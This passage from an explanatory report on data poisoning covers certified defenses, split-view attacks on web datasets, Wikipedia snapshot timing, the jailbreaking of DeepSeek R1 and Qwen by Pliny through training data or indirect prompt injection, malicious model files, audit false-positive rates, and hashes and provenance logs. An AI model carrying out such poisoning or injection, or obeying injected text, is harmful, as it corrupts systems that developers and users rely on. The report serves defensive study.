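The protection lowers accuracy because each classifier learns from very little data. The table shows the number of additions or removals for which at least half the test images were certain to still be classified correctly.

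| Dataset | Classifiers | Accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| German road signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

Nine changes are only 0.018% of CIFAR-10's training set, and Tran and colleagues' backdoor experiments used at least 250 poisoned images. An attack that exceeds the guaranteed number of changes may still fail, but the owner no longer has a proof that it will.

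This drawback may be partly unavoidable. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a general limit on how much poisoned data any learner can tolerate. If the conjecture is true, Deep Partition Aggregation comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided its classifiers learn as much as possible from few examples.

Defense is easier if the attacker can change labels but not images, because every classifier can then learn visual features from all the images and use only the labels in its own part of the data. With 1,000 classifiers on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi reached 89.0% accuracy this way, and at least half the test images were guaranteed to be classified correctly even if an attacker changed 392 labels.

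## Observations of datasets and models in use

Experiments show what poisoned data can do, but there is little evidence of how often anyone poisons the data that developers use. Researchers have shown that outsiders could have altered popular datasets cheaply, but claims of actual poisoning tend to be based on a model's behavior, without a check of its training data.

### Buying part of a dataset

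Many image datasets are too large to distribute as files, or would raise copyright and privacy problems, so their maintainers publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each image, and each user downloads the images separately. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the images can change after the list is published. If a domain's registration lapses, anyone can buy the domain and supply different images to later users. They call this attack split-view poisoning.

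"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports a check of ten datasets for expired domains that were on sale. For each dataset, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images, which is about 41,000 of the 408 million listed in LAION-400M. A dataset can be vulnerable to this attack from the day it is released. When COYO-700M came out in August 2022, after almost a year of collection, a buyer with $1,000 could already have controlled 0.1% of its images.

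To see whether people still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each and recorded the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they supplied no images. They also trained a model on a private copy of LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025%, without changing the captions. The attack changed the model's answer for a chosen image 60% of the time.

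Wikipedia, a common source of training text, is vulnerable in a different way because developers use twice-monthly snapshots made by copying its articles in a predictable order. An attacker who edits an article just before it is copied gets the edit into the snapshot, even if an editor reverses it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated from the timing of past edits that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English articles this way. The real figure would probably be lower, because Wikipedia limits rapid editing and blocks vandals.

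The opportunity for a split-view attack is very well documented, but there is no known case of its use. In CC3M, for which the researchers had the original images, only one domain had changed both its owner and its pictures, and the new owner was using it to show advertisements. The researchers also found no sign of an attack in LAION-400M, but that check was less thorough. About 180 million of the dataset's images had changed since its release, and the researchers sampled only a few thousand of the domains.

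### Wrong labels in public test sets

Test sets can contain wrong labels even when nobody has attacked them. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for such errors in ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. They used confident learning to flag labels that looked wrong, usually with out-of-fold predictions from cross-validation on the test set. Five paid workers then judged each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they judged each example in a sample of those flagged. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

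On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate was 0.15% for MNIST, 0.54% for CIFAR-10, 5.8% for the ImageNet validation set and about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. These are minimum figures because the workers checked only the examples that the method had flagged. On average, only 51% of the flagged labels were wrong, and for CIFAR-10 it was 54 out of 275.

The label errors look like ordinary mistakes, but they matter when an auditor compares two similar scores. In Gu and colleagues' MNIST experiment, the clean and backdoored networks' scores differed by about two images in 10,000, while the MNIST test set has at least 15 wrong labels.

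Wrong labels can also make a worse model score higher. On the mislabelled examples in ImageNet and CIFAR-10, larger networks were more likely to give the same wrong answer as the label, and those answers were scored as correct. Correcting the labels did not change how models ranked overall on either dataset, but Northcutt and colleagues calculated that if mislabelled examples were somewhat more common in ImageNet, the small network ResNet-18 would do better on corrected labels than the larger ResNet-50.

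### Reported poisoning of language models

A much-repeated claim of real poisoning concerns DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model released in January 2025. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) gives the first-hand account. Pliny is the pseudonym of someone known for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. A prompt that named Pliny and told R1 to free itself as Pliny had freed other models reportedly worked without an internet connection. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that R1 had trained on a public GitHub repository of Pliny's jailbreaks for more than 25 models.

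Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. They do not report examining the training data or testing a prompt that names somebody else. R1 might have learned about Pliny from news and social media, or its safeguards might have been weak enough for a similar prompt to work without any name. Because DeepSeek published R1's weights, researchers could run the model offline and repeat the prompt many times with Pliny's name and with an invented one. A much higher success rate with Pliny's name would suggest that R1 had learned something relevant about Pliny, but would not show which pages it came from.

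*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI, states as fact that Pliny the Liberator backdoored R1. Its only source for this is the post by Figueroa and Pliny, so it doesn't independently confirm the claim.

Pliny also got past the safeguards of another Chinese model, Qwen 2.5-Max, and some observers attributed this to poisoned training data too. But according to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, the method relied on the model's search tool, which fetched text that Pliny had put online months earlier. A researcher at the security company Cato Networks classified it as indirect prompt injection. In such an attack, the model reads hostile instructions while it is answering, so no audit of the training data would detect it.

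ExecutiveGov, a news site about US government contracting, describes research on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that tried to get AI models to repeat disinformation. Follow-up research found that popular chatbots cite domains linked to the network. The evidence of an attempt is fairly strong, but the citations don't show that the network changed any model's training, because a chatbot can cite a page it has just found through a search.

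TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who openly hope to poison AI models by filling the web with misleading material. Some artists use Nightshade, a program that alters pictures almost invisibly so that models misread them. These examples are good evidence that people intend to poison models, but not that any particular model has been damaged.

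### Malicious files in public collections

Attacks through shared model files are much better documented, but those found so far mostly involve malicious code rather than poisoned training. Some file formats can contain code that runs when a user loads the model, and this code can do harm even if the training data and weights are sound.

Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, ran 145,000 recently uploaded models in isolation and recorded what each one did to the computer. They confirmed 41 as malicious, all among the 105,000 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face (about 1 in 2,600). One file gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine, and users had downloaded it 108 times in three days. Ali and Case also cite an earlier scan that found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000.

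*The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (The Next Web, 2026) also reports hundreds of malicious entries on Hugging Face and on ClawHub, a collection of add-ons for AI agents. None of these counts measures how many public models have a backdoor in their weights.

The scan showed that an audit for something rare can produce mostly false positives. Ali and Case also checked 10,000 of the models with four scanners that inspect files without running them. Together the scanners flagged 565 models, of which only 8 (1.4%) were malicious on inspection.

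One of the four, ModelScan, had seemed far more reliable on a benchmark of 84 malicious and 252 harmless files. It caught 89% of the malicious files and flagged 6% of the harmless ones, so 82% of its alarms were correct. At the same rates, in a collection of 10,000 models with 8 malicious ones, it would raise about 7 correct alarms and 630 false ones. Only about 1% of its alarms would be correct, and only because malicious files are much rarer there than in the benchmark.

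### How many alarms would be correct

The same arithmetic applies to audits for poison. If a share π of the items are poisoned, and an audit has a true-positive rate d and a false-positive rate a, the share of its alarms that are correct is

πd / ( πd + (1 − π)a )

Suppose a site has 100,000 models and 1 in 1,000 is poisoned. An audit that detects 88% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones would find 88 of the 100 poisoned models, but it would also flag 1,998 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only about 4% of the models it flagged would be poisoned.

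Bullwinkel and colleagues reported the 88% detection rate for the Microsoft scanner on fixed-output backdoors. The 2% false-positive rate is an assumption, because the scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models tested. A true rate of 2% would produce that result 77% of the time, but the true rate could be as high as about 21%. The table shows how much this difference in false-positive rate matters. It also repeats the calculation for a corpus of 100 million documents that contains 250 poisoned ones, the number that was enough in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiment. Every row assumes 88% detection.

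| Collection | Poisoned | False-positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 models | 100 | 21% | 88 | About 21,000 | 0.4% |
| 100,000 models | 100 | 2% | 88 | About 2,000 | 4% |
| 100,000 models | 100 | 0.1% | 88 | About 100 | 47% |
| 100 million documents | 250 | 2% | 220 | About 2 million | 0.01% |
| 100 million documents | 250 | 0.1% | 220 | About 100,000 | 0.2% |

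A scanner's false-positive rate would have to be about 0.09% for half of its alarms about models to be correct. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, the scanner's developers would have to test about 3,400 clean models without a false alarm.

A scanner with many false alarms can still be useful if checking them takes little work. The Microsoft scanner produces a candidate trigger, which a reviewer can test on new prompts. A second test with the same error rates would leave 77 poisoned models and 40 clean ones flagged, if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. The mistakes would probably overlap, since odd behavior in a clean model may cause false alarms in both tests.

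A developer can discard flagged documents without reading them. In the fourth row, this would leave only 30 poisoned documents, probably too few for the attack to work.

Banerjee and Aarne are more pessimistic about filters. In their example, a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, so an attacker would need to place 250,000 for 250 to get through. That is still only 0.00029% of the text for a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens. But placing 250,000 documents is much harder than placing 250, and would be easier to notice. A better reason for pessimism is that attackers can write poison that a particular filter misses. Banerjee and Aarne cite the Phantom Transfer attack, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

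They conclude that data auditing "remains significantly underdeveloped", and they say the same of model audits, infrastructure security and monitoring during use. Their judgement about data fits the experimental record, but they go slightly too far in saying that they know of no technique for detecting subliminal learning, since divergence tokens offer a partial one.

### Hashes, provenance records and signed logs

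Developers can also prevent some poisoning by controlling where data comes from and checking whether it has changed on the way. The simplest tool is a cryptographic hash, a short number calculated from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash, and finding a different file with the same hash would take an infeasible amount of computing. If a maintainer publishes the hash of every image when collecting it, users can stop split-view poisoning by rejecting any image that no longer matches its hash.

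After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the datasets began to publish SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the program used for about three quarters of the downloads they had observed. However, three large datasets released after the warning had no hashes. Two older face datasets already had them, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

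Requiring exact hash matches also discards harmless images. Of CC3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Website owners had resized, cropped or re-encoded many of the others. A perceptual hash tolerates such changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image that still matches.

Hashes don't help if the content was already bad when the maintainer calculated them, so a Wikipedia snapshot that includes vandalism still has a valid hash. Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia hold back each snapshot and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of reversals made in time from 50% to 90%. Edits reversed after more than a day would still get through, as would subtle changes that no editor recognised as malicious.

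A provenance record lists where each example came from, when it was collected and what happened to it afterwards. When an AI model wrote the text, Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which one, as a precaution against subliminal learning. With these records, a dataset owner can split cross-validation folds by source, or remove everything from one supplier after an incident. A web address alone is a poor record of origin because it stays the same when the domain gets a new owner.

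Whoever keeps the records could also falsify them later. A signed log makes this harder. Each new entry includes a hash that depends on all the earlier ones:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

In a hash-chained dataset log, changing an old entry changes every later hash, so anyone who saved a recent hash can detect the change. A digital signature on an entry shows which key approved it. If the log is public, users can check that a maintainer gives everyone the same dataset. But an employee with a valid key can sign a false entry, and even an accurate entry can describe poisoned data. If a correctly labelled photograph was poisoned by a slight alteration before it was collected, its hash, record and signature would all be valid.

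### Official guidance and law

The 2025 taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, by Vassilev and colleagues, gives developers a common vocabulary for attacks and defences. It is voluntary and sets no pass mark for an audit. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners issued more practical guidance on AI data security the same year. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, organisations should verify where data comes from when they collect it and carry out quality controls.

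The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of this for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. According to Segre's *Envenenar la IA* ("Poisoning AI"), a Spanish newspaper article, Article 10 requires developers to manage their data carefully, including where it comes from and how it is collected. Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to manipulate their training data. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products, so developers need to check which dates are in force.
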